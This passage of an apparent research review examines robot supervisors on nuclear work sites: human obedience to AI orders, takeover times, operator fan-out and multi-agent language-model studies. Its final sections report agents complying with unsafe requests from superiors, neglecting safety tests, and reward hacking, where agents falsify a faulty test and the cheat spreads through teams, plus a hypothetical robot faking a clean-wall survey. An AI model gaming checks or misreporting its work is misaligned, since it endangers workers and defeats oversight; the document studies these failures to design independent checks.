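To address the complaint that the salary cut was imaginary, the fourth experiment led participants to believe that they were setting a bonus for a real partner. The supervisor told them to give only 8 cents, saying that parents of young children are tired and distracted. The gap between human and AI supervisors was about the same as before.

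The second and third experiments tested possible explanations. In the second, participants gave the same weight to an AI with a human voice and a supposed ability to feel emotions as to one with a robotic voice and no such ability. In the third, they gave no more weight to a human supervisor with little empathy or foresight than to the AI. Participants may therefore have been responding to how well they thought the supervisor understood the situation. That does not explain why they gave the more human AI no extra weight, since they did think it had more of a mind.

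All four experiments used only unethical orders, so they cannot separate moral resistance from a general habit of giving a machine's figure less weight. A worker with that habit would also discount a correct order to leave. On average, participants still moved about a quarter of the way towards the AI's figure, which made the outcome worse for the single parent.

In an exploratory analysis of the first experiment, the difference between human and AI was largest among people who usually follow their superiors without objection. Older participants and those with more work experience also gave the AI relatively less weight. An experienced crew might therefore resist a robot supervisor more than the students in most laboratory studies would, although a recommendation about someone's salary is a poor model for an instruction about the crew's own safety.

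### Letting a machine share out the work

People have given up scheduling more willingly than other functions, at least in one experiment. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues had 24 people each lead a team with a robot and a human assistant. Each team fetched and assembled eight kits of Lego parts under constraints borrowed from manufacturing. For example, only one member could use a fetching station at a time, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

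Every participant worked under three arrangements: allocating all the tasks themselves, choosing only their own tasks and leaving the rest to the robot, and letting the robot allocate everything. In all three, the robot's software decided the order of the tasks and sent each team member a message when it was time to start one. The experiment is therefore one of the closest to having a robot supervisor in the sense used here.

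| Who allocated the tasks | Planning time | Assembly time |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| The participant for themselves, the robot for the others | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it allocated everything, and least willing when they had to do all the allocating themselves. Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to prefer sharing the decision. Compared with full human control, the robot saved 285 seconds of planning and 62 seconds of assembly. The participants had planned on paper, for three team members, with no practice, and one called it "a headache". An experienced foreman would probably have lost less time and minded the planning less.

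The preference was also not unanimous. One participant found "something soul-sucking" in taking the thinking away from workers, and some wanted the robot to assign tasks but let people override it when they were bored or overwhelmed. On a hazardous site, the stronger reason to allow overrides would be that workers may know about problems the schedule doesn't include, such as a colleague's sore shoulder or a torn glove.

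When participants allocated work together with the robot, they gave themselves about 12 per cent more work than the robot would have given them. This is harmless in a Lego task, but a crew leader who did the same in a contaminated room would use up his or her dose budget first and might have to leave before the job was done. A machine that counted everyone's dose would at least show that this was happening.

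A second experiment replaced the robot with a human co-leader, who pretended to plan with pen and paper while the same software produced the schedule. Participants reported that they trusted and respected the human more than others had reported for the robot. But authority over the schedule raised people's opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the human. Letting a machine schedule the work may therefore improve a crew's opinion of it, provided its schedules are good.

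Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, found almost the opposite with 14 participants. Each person worked with a robotic arm to assemble two figures from 14 flat coloured pieces. In one condition, people placed whatever pieces they liked and told the robot in ordinary language what to do, and it worked around them. In the other, a screen assigned every piece to the person or the robot. Twelve participants preferred choosing, one preferred the assignments, and one had no preference. When people chose, the teams also finished faster and participants reported less frustration.

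The two experiments made different comparisons, which helps reconcile their headline results. Gombolay and colleagues compared a good schedule with a tiresome planning exercise. Merlo and colleagues compared free choice, which took no planning, with a simple rule that usually gave people the nearest available piece, without explanation. Only 31 per cent of participants could identify what the rule depended on. Merlo and colleagues' system also let people give the robot orders, so participants' preference may be partly for commanding the robot and partly for choosing their own work. Fourteen people are too few to separate these two preferences.

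Together the experiments suggest that people accept a machine's allocation of work when the problem is hard and the machine visibly solves it better, and resent it when they could easily have decided for themselves. Allocating work by dose is hard because nobody can see how much of a colleague's dose budget is left. But a worker can easily decide in what order to wipe down three shelves, so a robot supervisor that dictated the order would annoy people for little benefit.

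### Pay, credit and blame

Supervisors also judge people's work. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) set up a workplace in the video game Minecraft, where 382 experienced players tried three times to make an iron pickaxe in ten minutes. After each attempt, a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned them 0, 20 or 50 cents. The manager was a skilled human player, a human advised by an AI, an AI that applied rules about the player's progress, or an AI trained on other people's ratings of game videos.

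The rule-based AI paid workers an average of 18 cents a round, about 40 per cent less than the 29 cents human managers paid. Its workers rated their treatment as no less fair and showed no detectable loss of motivation. The video-trained AI paid only 11 cents, and both perceived fairness and motivation fell. Workers under human managers thought a rating unfair when it was lower than their opinion of themselves. This link was much weaker under the rule-based AI, perhaps because people take a low rating from a machine less personally.

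The finding needs qualifying, because no worker experienced a wage cut. Each had a single type of manager throughout and could not see what others earned. The rule-based AI rated 88 per cent of attempts as intermediate, which was also how most workers had rated themselves, while the human managers were more generous and rated 46 per cent as advanced. Much of the "cut" was therefore a bonus that workers under the AI did not receive.

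The rule-based AI may also have reduced motivation, although the experiment detected no loss. The best estimate was a small drop, half as large as the drop under the video-trained AI, and the margin of error included both zero and a drop larger than the one under the video-trained AI.

Even so, the muted reaction could matter for safety, because managers learn from complaints that conditions have become unreasonable. If workers accepted a robot's decision to shorten their breaks as an impersonal fact, but would have argued with a foreman who made the same decision, the human overseer would lose an early warning. Dong and colleagues point out that their participants could not talk to one another or to the manager. A real crew could, so grievances might build faster.

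Blame followed a different pattern in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004), in which 292 students collected parts for an assembly team with a partner who knew where everything was. The partner was a man, a robot with a face and clothes, or the same robot in a metal box, and written instructions described the partner as the student's supervisor, equal or subordinate. A hidden operator controlled the robot and spoke for it. The task included deliberate problems, such as a drawer with too few parts of the right colour, so that students had to decide whether to consult their partner.

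Calling the robot a supervisor did not make students rely on it more or significantly reduce their own sense of responsibility. But students blamed the robot more when it was the supervisor (an average of 3.83 on a seven-point scale) than when it was an equal (3.07) or a subordinate (3.13). They also gave the supervisor less credit for what went well. The robot had no real power as supervisor and mostly answered questions about drawers. Hinds and colleagues suggest that people may resent a supervisor without matching skill or authority. People might respond better to a robot that really did track everyone's dose.

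Appearance had a clearer effect on responsibility. Students rated their own sense of responsibility at 4.64 out of 7 when working with the human-like robot and 5.02 with the machine-like one. The difference is modest, but it is a reason to make a robot supervisor look like equipment, because a worker who feels responsible is more likely to question a reading that seems wrong. Hinds and colleagues similarly recommend machine-like robots when the robot is likely to be unreliable, and human-like ones when people need to hand over responsibility and complacency is not a major concern.

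### Disobedience and blind obedience

Too little and too much compliance are separate risks, and a single obedience rate doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose a robot gives 100 orders, of which 95 are right and 5 are wrong. A crew that obeys 63 per cent of orders (the Polish figure), regardless of their merit, ignores about 35 right orders and follows 3 wrong ones, while a crew that obeys everything ignores none and follows all 5 wrong ones. The second crew therefore carries out about 35 more right orders and 2 more wrong ones, which is better overall unless following a wrong order does at least about 19 times as much harm as ignoring a right one.

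A needless withdrawal usually does far less harm than a mistaken entry, so a site would want workers to leave at once when the robot tells them to, but to check before they go in. The best crew would also tell right orders from wrong ones, which neither of the imaginary crews does. To do this, workers need information from outside the robot, such as a second dose meter, and training in when to trust each source.

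None of the experiments measured both kinds of error in the same people. The file-renaming studies show how often people give up on a pointless but harmless order, and the evacuation study shows how often they follow a doubtful one. Averaging the two results would not show that people trust robots about the right amount.

Danger could change both rates. Someone who stops renaming files loses nothing, but someone who ignores an order to leave a contaminated room may be hurt. Fear should therefore make people quicker to obey orders to leave and slower to obey orders to enter. However, people cannot feel or smell radiation at the levels that matter for a dose budget, so a worker's fear would depend on an instrument, possibly the same one the robot was using.

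Training could also make workers either less or more likely to obey a robot. A qualified worker, unlike most participants in these studies, knows what a valid permit looks like and has grounds to refuse an order that violates it. But that worker has also spent years learning to follow procedures, and might treat the robot's instructions as another procedure.

The effect of working under the same robot for a long time is the hardest to guess. The Manitoba sessions lasted up to 80 minutes and the Minecraft sessions about 40, and no participant worked under the same machine for weeks. Over months, a crew would learn where the robot tended to be wrong, if it was wrong often enough for them to notice. If it was almost always right, they might stop checking, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators. To find out whether this was happening, a site would have to record refusals of correct orders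 separately from obedience to mistaken ones, and it would need to measure the hazard independently to know which orders were mistaken.

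## Experiments and field trials on taking back control

A worker who thinks a robot supervisor has given a wrong order needs to be able to appeal to a person who can take charge. On a hazardous site, the takeover time that matters is how long this person needs, after being asked to take control, to understand the situation and act correctly. Driving researchers usually define takeover time more narrowly, as the time until the driver first intervenes, whether or not the driver understands the situation. They have measured this hundreds of times, mostly in simulators. Studies of operators on nuclear tasks are far rarer, and those operators usually had control from the start. The measurements are therefore a better guide to the sequence of events in a takeover than to how many minutes a site would need.

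### Losing track of an automated process

Someone who watches a machine do a job tends to look at it less often than someone doing the job, and to take in less each time, because no decision depends on what they see. Their knowledge of the situation then becomes outdated. An overseer may remember a worker at the far wall with 20 minutes of safe working time left, when the worker has since moved to a hotter spot and has only eight. Over months, overseers also lose their skill at running the job, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators. An hour-long experiment can test for reduced attention and outdated knowledge, but it provides very little evidence about the loss of skill.

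Psychologists use the term situation awareness for knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to reach decisions, and then made the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working.

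*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later experiment on a dynamic control task, found that people coped worse with a machine's failure when the machine had been carrying out the task. This suggests that carrying out the task is the part of the work that matters for recovery. In supervision, that part is mostly talking to the crew. If the result holds for supervision, a supervisor who gives orders on a machine's advice should recover better from a breakdown than one who listens while the machine gives them.

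Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined data from 18 experiments. They ranked each system by its degree of automation, which rises when a machine covers later stages of a task or has more authority within a stage. Higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but they also reduced situation awareness and worsened performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions. On a work site, that is roughly the step from a screen that shows everyone's remaining stay time to a machine that picks who leaves.

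Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these 18 experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. Like the sociologist Charles Perrow, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so we cannot deduce their behaviour from results on small tasks. This is a good reason not to assume that the effects would be the same size in complex workplaces. It seems safer to assume that they would run in the same direction, since it is hard to see why a more complicated job would be easier to take over without preparation.

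Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, and some found that mental workload was much like that of ordinary driving. People supervising robots may not inevitably stop watching, but a site could not count on them to keep watching.

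### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Almost all the studies used simulators, and five used a real car. They provided 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with an overall mean of 2.72. Timing stopped when the driver braked, steered or pressed a button, whether or not that was the right thing to do.

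Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of each:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 seconds |
| Watching or reading something, hands free | +0.29 seconds |
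| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice deserves the most attention, because a single earlier takeover cut a response time of under three seconds by one second. Participants who meet several emergencies in an afternoon are better prepared than an overseer who meets one in two years.

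Takeover time also depends on how much time people think they have. The longest average, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. According to EE World Online, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers in non-critical conditions took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish the ability to take over from the motivation to do so. Similarly, timing a routine shift change on a nuclear site would not show how fast the same people could manage an urgent handover.

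Two members of Zhang's team, Martens and Zhang (2020), also point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers may take much longer than the means suggest, and that collisions occur among these outliers. They add that the analysis covered the speed of takeovers but not their quality.

A more recent review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), examines how much warning a car should give before the driver has to take over. Many experiments allow seven seconds, which several researchers consider too little for distracted drivers. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the researchers recommended a warning 6 seconds longer than that. However, drivers may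 treat a request that comes too early as a false alarm.

Liang and colleagues also calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the mean in Zhang's collection. The difference is probably partly due to test drivers expecting to intervene. An equally alert overseer would be valuable, but if Bainbridge is right, an overseer is unlikely to stay that alert through a quiet shift.

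### Touching the controls and understanding the scene

A hand on the wheel shows that the driver has reacted, and not much more. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed the steps separately. Their 60 participants, aged 20 to 76, sat in a simulator, and some of them played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself. After a request to take over, 90 per cent of the highly distracted drivers had reached each step by these times:

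| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Looking at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 seconds |
| First glances at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

For several seconds, some drivers were in sole control of a car without having checked its speed or what was behind it. Automation explains only part of this delay, because people who had been driving by hand all along also took time to make these checks after a warning. The distracted drivers took up to five seconds longer than these manual drivers. Even drivers whose only job was to monitor the automated car reacted late.

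Drivers can glance at a mirror before they understand the traffic around them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated motorway clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the four or six surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. They stopped getting better at placing the cars once clips reached 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

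These drivers were young and only had to look, so real takeovers may go worse. Lu and colleagues cite simulator research suggesting that drivers can need 20 or even 40 seconds to steady a car fully after taking control. The gap between judging positions and judging speeds has a close parallel on a contaminated site, where a new supervisor might see from a plan where five workers are standing and only later work out whose dose is rising fastest.

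### Why a crew may take longer than a car

A driver can see much of what they need through the windscreen, but a new supervisor has to know about the dose budgets, hold points and permit, which someone has to find in records. If the robot supervisor has failed, those records may be wrong or inaccessible.

A driver also controls the car directly, while a supervisor relies on people to hear the order, believe it comes from whoever is now in charge, and carry it out. Even at 20 seconds per person, checking on and talking to a crew of six takes two minutes. Braking is usually a sensible first move in a car, but ordering everyone out at once could leave workers queuing in the most radioactive part of the corridor.

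Taking back control is easier in some ways on a work site than in a car. Workers can tell the overseer what they are doing and keep one another safe during the takeover. Many jobs can also pause for several minutes without harm. The safe time for a takeover therefore depends as much on the design of the job as on the overseer's speed.

### A nuclear emergency exercise

In *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022), who trained as operators themselves, report field evidence on operators from a five-day exercise in Karlsruhe. The host was Kerntechnische Hilfsdienst (KHG), which the German nuclear industry set up in 1977 to respond to accidents. KHG's head of operations is responsible for the crew's safety, the equipment and the plan, and can intervene in the robots' tasks. The operators work in a truck with filtered air, parked at a safe distance.

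The main robot, Telemax, has wheels, retractable flippers for obstacles, four cameras and an arm with a gripper. A smaller robot on a cable followed it and filmed it from outside. Each had its own operator, and neither had any autonomy. In the main mission, the operator drove Telemax to a mock-up of a contaminated room and pulled the door open with a wire loop while reversing the whole robot. The operator then drove it up a ramp and used it to search the floor for an object the size of an AA battery. The operator had to take the lid off a shielded container, put the object inside, close it and bring the robot back out the same way.

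Three trainees took about 65 minutes on average to run the mission, and two of them needed help. A colleague acting as a safety spotter near the robot talked the operator through getting it out. Nobody could have stood there in a really contaminated room, so the trainees would probably have done worse in one. Chiou and colleagues report that operators made many unnecessary movements under stress and tired quickly.

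They say performance was limited mainly by the demands on the operator's attention, for two reasons. The operator had difficulty seeing because the cameras had narrow views, the lighting was poor and the picture quality fluctuated. The robot, especially its arm, was also hard to control by hand. Each problem made the other worse because the operator had to deal with both at the same time.

Better cameras and maps would ease only the first problem, so Chiou and colleagues recommend variable autonomy, a design in which the level of automation can change during the task. The robot might drive itself through a safe area while the operator studies the surroundings, then return to manual control for a delicate grasp or an unforeseen fault. The researchers also expect cautious organisations to accept a gradual change more readily than full autonomy, and KHG's operators told them much the same.

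The exercise did not test this advice, and the account of it draws on notes, photographs, video and informal conversations. But if one robot took all of a trainee's concentration for an hour, an overseer could hardly take manual control of a robot and command a crew at the same time. A site whose fallback plan relied on both would need two people.

### Sharing control with the robot

*Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) reports that operators performed better when they could switch between driving a robot and letting it navigate than when they had only one mode. In a simulated arena, results improved further when software could also start a switch, and operators did better on a second task they had to perform alongside the driving.

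On a real robot, the software switched control without accounting for enough of the context, which led to conflict with the operator over who was in charge. If a robot were supervising a crew, such a conflict would give the workers two contradictory orders, and they would have to choose which to follow. Letting a robot supervisor take back authority on its own initiative would therefore be riskier than letting a robot take back its own steering.

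Marturi, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2017) compared manual and partly automated control of a robot arm in *Towards Advanced Robotic Manipulations for Nuclear Decommissioning*. Under manual control, ten novices used a gamepad and camera views to stack three wooden cubes, a stand-in for packing waste into containers. Each had three attempts while recorded industrial noise played. With partial automation, a person selected the block with a few mouse clicks and software guided the arm by camera.

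The novices succeeded in 74 per cent of attempts and the semi-autonomous system in eight runs out of ten, a difference too small to show that either was more reliable. The system was faster, averaging 49.3 seconds for the three cubes, though experienced operators would presumably narrow that gap. It also hit nothing, while novices caused collisions when they misjudged the camera views. Both of the system's failures happened when the software lost track of a cube. The experiment did not measure how quickly a person could finish the job after the tracking failed, which would have been the useful result for studying takeovers.

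In another task, pressing three buttons with the arm, the success rate fell from 95 per cent in quiet to 87 per cent with noise. The noisy attempts came last, when practice should have helped, so the true effect of noise may be larger. This is relevant to overseers who must take charge while alarms are sounding.

### How many machines one person can oversee

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can keep working. A common estimate is

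fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend with it before it can carry on. If each robot runs for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the operator can serve four others while the first one runs. The fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5.

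This works only if the robots take turns. Five robots fill every minute of a 15-minute cycle, so a robot that calls early has to wait. The next table is calculated for robots that call at random. The averages are still 12 and 3 minutes, but individual times vary widely, following exponential distributions, and the operator answers calls one at a time in order of arrival. The last column uses the two and a half minutes that the worker at the contaminated wall had left.

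| Robots | Calls that have to wait | Average wait over all calls | Calls that wait more than 2.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.6 minutes | 9% |
| 3 | 38% | 1.4 minutes | 20% |
| 4 | 55% | 2.4 minutes | 32% |
| 5 | 69% | 3.7 minutes | 46% |

An operator who had to start on nine out of ten calls within two and a half minutes could oversee two of these robots instead of five. Waits are longer when calls have a common cause. If a radio relay fails and all five robots stop together, the last one waits 12 minutes. With two robots, the second waits three minutes. Where every machine may call at once and none can safely wait two and a half minutes, an operator can safely oversee only one machine.

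The number of robots one operator can control depends on the task. Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025), in *Should we get involved?*, cite a simulation of surveillance drones by Humann and Pollard in which one operator could effectively control up to three. In their own simulation, teams of 4 to 10 robots did nuclear jobs such as mapping a room, finding radiation and moving barrels. Software assigned the tasks, and a simulated operator either stayed out, collaborated or intervened. They ran each arrangement 40 times.

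Collaborating meant driving a robot through the task it already had. Intervening meant taking a robot away for another purpose, so its task failed and the software had to reassign it. The table gives the results for teams under central control, in which at most seven requests could succeed per run.

| Operator's role | Requests completed, 4 robots | Requests completed, 10 robots | Completion time compared with no operator |
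|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.85 | 6.45 | – |
| Collaborating | 6.37 | 6.88 | 10% shorter with either team |
| Intervening | 3.85 | 6.20 | 15% longer with 4 robots, 11% longer with 10 |

Much of this follows from the simulation's assumptions. It set a robot's chance of failure at the sum of its accumulated dose and the task's difficulty, divided by 200, and collaboration cut the difficulty to a third. A robot with a dose of 20 and a task of difficulty 60 would fail 40 per cent of the time alone and 20 per cent of the time with collaboration. The simulation also defined intervention as harmful. No real operator took part, so the results cannot show whether people help by taking the controls.

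When one robot was pulled away, a team of four completed about two fewer requests, but a team of ten completed only a quarter of a request fewer, because it had other robots to send. The same probably applies to human crews. Calling one worker out of a small team may stop the job, so the overseer should first know whether anyone else has enough dose budget left to replace them.

### Taking over people from a machine

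Several of these findings should carry over to someone overseeing a robot supervisor. People can take control before they understand what they are controlling, so a site should not count a pressed button or a spoken "I have it" as a completed takeover. Practice makes takeovers faster. Overseers who still give some of the orders probably keep a better understanding of the job. The measured takeover times don't carry over, because they describe people resuming a familiar skill on a single machine.

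The fan-out formula is hard to apply to robots that supervise people. Someone overseeing one robot supervisor nominally has a single machine to watch, but if it fails, everyone it was directing may need an answer at once, which is the formula's worst case. Workers also can't always stop and wait their turn as robots often can, because a person waiting in a contaminated room keeps receiving a dose.

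None of these studies had a person take over a crew of people from a machine. Such an experiment could be run without radiation, in a mock-up like KHG's with simulated dose meters. A machine would direct a trained crew for several shifts and fail without warning in some of them, either by going silent or by giving wrong orders. Researchers would record how long the overseer took to state correctly who was inside and how much time each worker had left, and how long it took until every worker was following a correct order.

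In a comparison group, overseers would direct the crew themselves, with advice from the machine, until the same failure occurred. The trial would also have to count the workers who kept obeying the machine after the overseer took charge. Drivers do not face this problem, because a car stops following the automation's instructions once they switch it off.

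## Simulations of machines supervising machines

A robot supervisor would direct other robots as well as people. It might send one robot to strip a wall, another to measure what is left and a third to remove the waste, then plan the next step from their reports. This hierarchy could catch errors, because a machine can check another machine's work all day without losing attention, but it could also pass errors on if the robots carry out a bad order or the supervisor accepts a bad report.

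Most of the evidence comes from language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, working as agents that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. These agents wrote code or held conversations. They had no physical sensors, dose limits or certified safety controller (a separate, approved device that stops a machine when it breaches a set limit). Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often robots would fail in a contaminated building, though robots may well fail in the same ways.

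### Unsafe requests from a superior

People's obedience to robots varied widely with the task, but language models deferred to rank slightly but consistently. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave two agents one of 14 pairs of roles, such as police captain and lieutenant or laboratory director and technician. One agent then made a request that a model should refuse, and GPT-5 judged whether the other complied.

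| Model | Complied with a subordinate | Complied with a superior |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Higher rank raised compliance by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points, but every model still refused most requests from a superior. The compliance rates are uncertain because human raters disagreed with the judge on about one conversation in five, which is more often than the agents complied. The difference between ranks is more credible, unless the roles also influenced the judge. One of the requests was for a dirty joke, which is very different from an order to enter a room.

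An instruction to ignore rank cut GPT-5's compliance with a superior's requests to 0.3 per cent. Qwen, given the same instruction, still complied with 8.2 per cent, so a site could not assume that the instruction would work on every machine.

The wording of the hierarchy also matters. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), stating whose judgement took precedence produced a 35 per cent asymmetry between the partners. Describing one partner's credentials and expertise produced a 6 per cent asymmetry, which could easily be chance. An engineer who writes "the supervisor's judgement takes precedence" into a cleaning robot's instructions should therefore probably add exceptions, starting with the robot's own radiation readings.

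*Belief in Authority* (2026) attributes the influence of authoritative agents to the fact that they held their positions while the others gave way. Their neutral responses did not have this influence. A robot supervisor would therefore do better to ask for a reading before saying what it expects.

### Nobody checks the whole job

A team can also fail when nobody gives it a bad order. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents build a program that decided which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of the 28 sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Meeting the first target meant catching 27 cases, which would raise the average to at least $1,445. The budget covered treatment for only 14 people,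 so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not communicate with one another. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. For each alternative, the table shows the percentage of sepsis cases it caught minus the percentage the plain team caught.

| Model | One agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with lead and document |
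|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |

To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues looked for diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Another model read every transcript and recorded whether any agent had tested the assembled program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. It also recorded agents that passed the problem to a colleague or argued that it needed no fixing. The model had to support each finding with a verbatim quotation from the transcript.

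Averaged across the models, a single agent caught the problem in 24 percentage points more cases than a team did. After adjusting for whether the agents ran tests, noticed the problem and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points. This suggests that missing checks account for most of the gap, but the researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so something else may have caused both the checks and the better results.

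The group chat helped Mythos Preview a great deal but did not help Opus 4.6. Mutual review was no more reliable than the chat, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Reviewers approved one piece of work at a time, and the harm may have appeared only when the pieces ran together. A cleaning job could go wrong in the same way if one robot checked the stripping, another checked the waste container, and none surveyed the finished room.

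The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole program and authorized to change any part of it. Neither giving every coder that responsibility nor telling coders to report concerns to the manager reliably closed the gap. The second arrangement resembles a stop-work rule that sends workers through their supervisor. On a site, these results favour giving the final survey, and the power to put the job on hold, to one named machine or person other than the robot that assigns the work.

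The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the job, barely changed how often agents tested the program. It seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program, which would explain why it increased the lead somewhat.

Higher scores do not necessarily mean better judgement, though. A program that treated everyone would catch every case, and some of the gain over a single agent may come from such excess caution. Similarly, a fleet that declared every wall contaminated would be just as safe, but it would never finish the job.

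The safety lead helped much less on a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. The lead alone improved the safety score by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 8.5 for the lead with the document and 12.4 for a single agent. Plain teams noticed harm in only about 7 per cent of runs, compared with 27 per cent in the sepsis task. Contamination that a robot has no instrument to detect may be more like the news task, and a lead without the right detector would not help much.

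### How an accepted cheat spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes agents that sometimes falsified checks, whereas Srinivasan's agents neglected them. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The agents could report the fault or submit honest code and fail. Their instructions forbade them to write code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

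When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Those teams all used one OpenAI model. Later experiments controlled how many cheats the record contained. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent in another model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Whether cheating spreads therefore depends on the model, and a site could test for it before buying.

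Catching cheats had a limited effect on later agents. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Timing mattered more. After an honest agent gave a warning, 20 per cent cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the record already showed it as accepted.

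Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and no submission carried a label. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

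### A false report of a clean surface

Suppose ten robots each clean and survey one wall, and one wall can't be cleaned to the required limit in the time allowed. The robot assigned to that wall gets a passing result by measuring only the cleanest patch. If the robot supervisor accepts the report, people may enter without the protection they need. The accepted report also shows the other nine robots that this method passes.

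If none of them copies it, a second survey of one wall chosen at random has a one in ten chance of finding the false report. If they copy it at the rate in Vaid's teams, an average of about 9.5 of the ten reports will be false, and the same survey will find one about 95 per cent of the time. Comparing the robots' reports with one another would reveal nothing, because nearly all of them would show clean walls. (The 94 per cent comes from code, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.)

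Independent checks are therefore most useful when cheating has spread. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. The equivalent for a cleaning robot is a swab from a spot it could not predict, measured with a different instrument. The supervisor should treat the wall as contaminated until that swab comes back clean. Existing hold points work in much the same way.

A certified safety controller would probably miss the false report. It might stop an arm that moves too fast, but it responds to its own measurements and doesn't assess the wall. In one respect, a wall is easier to check than a program's output, because the contamination stays there for somebody else to measure.

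Starting each room with a fresh agent might also help. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

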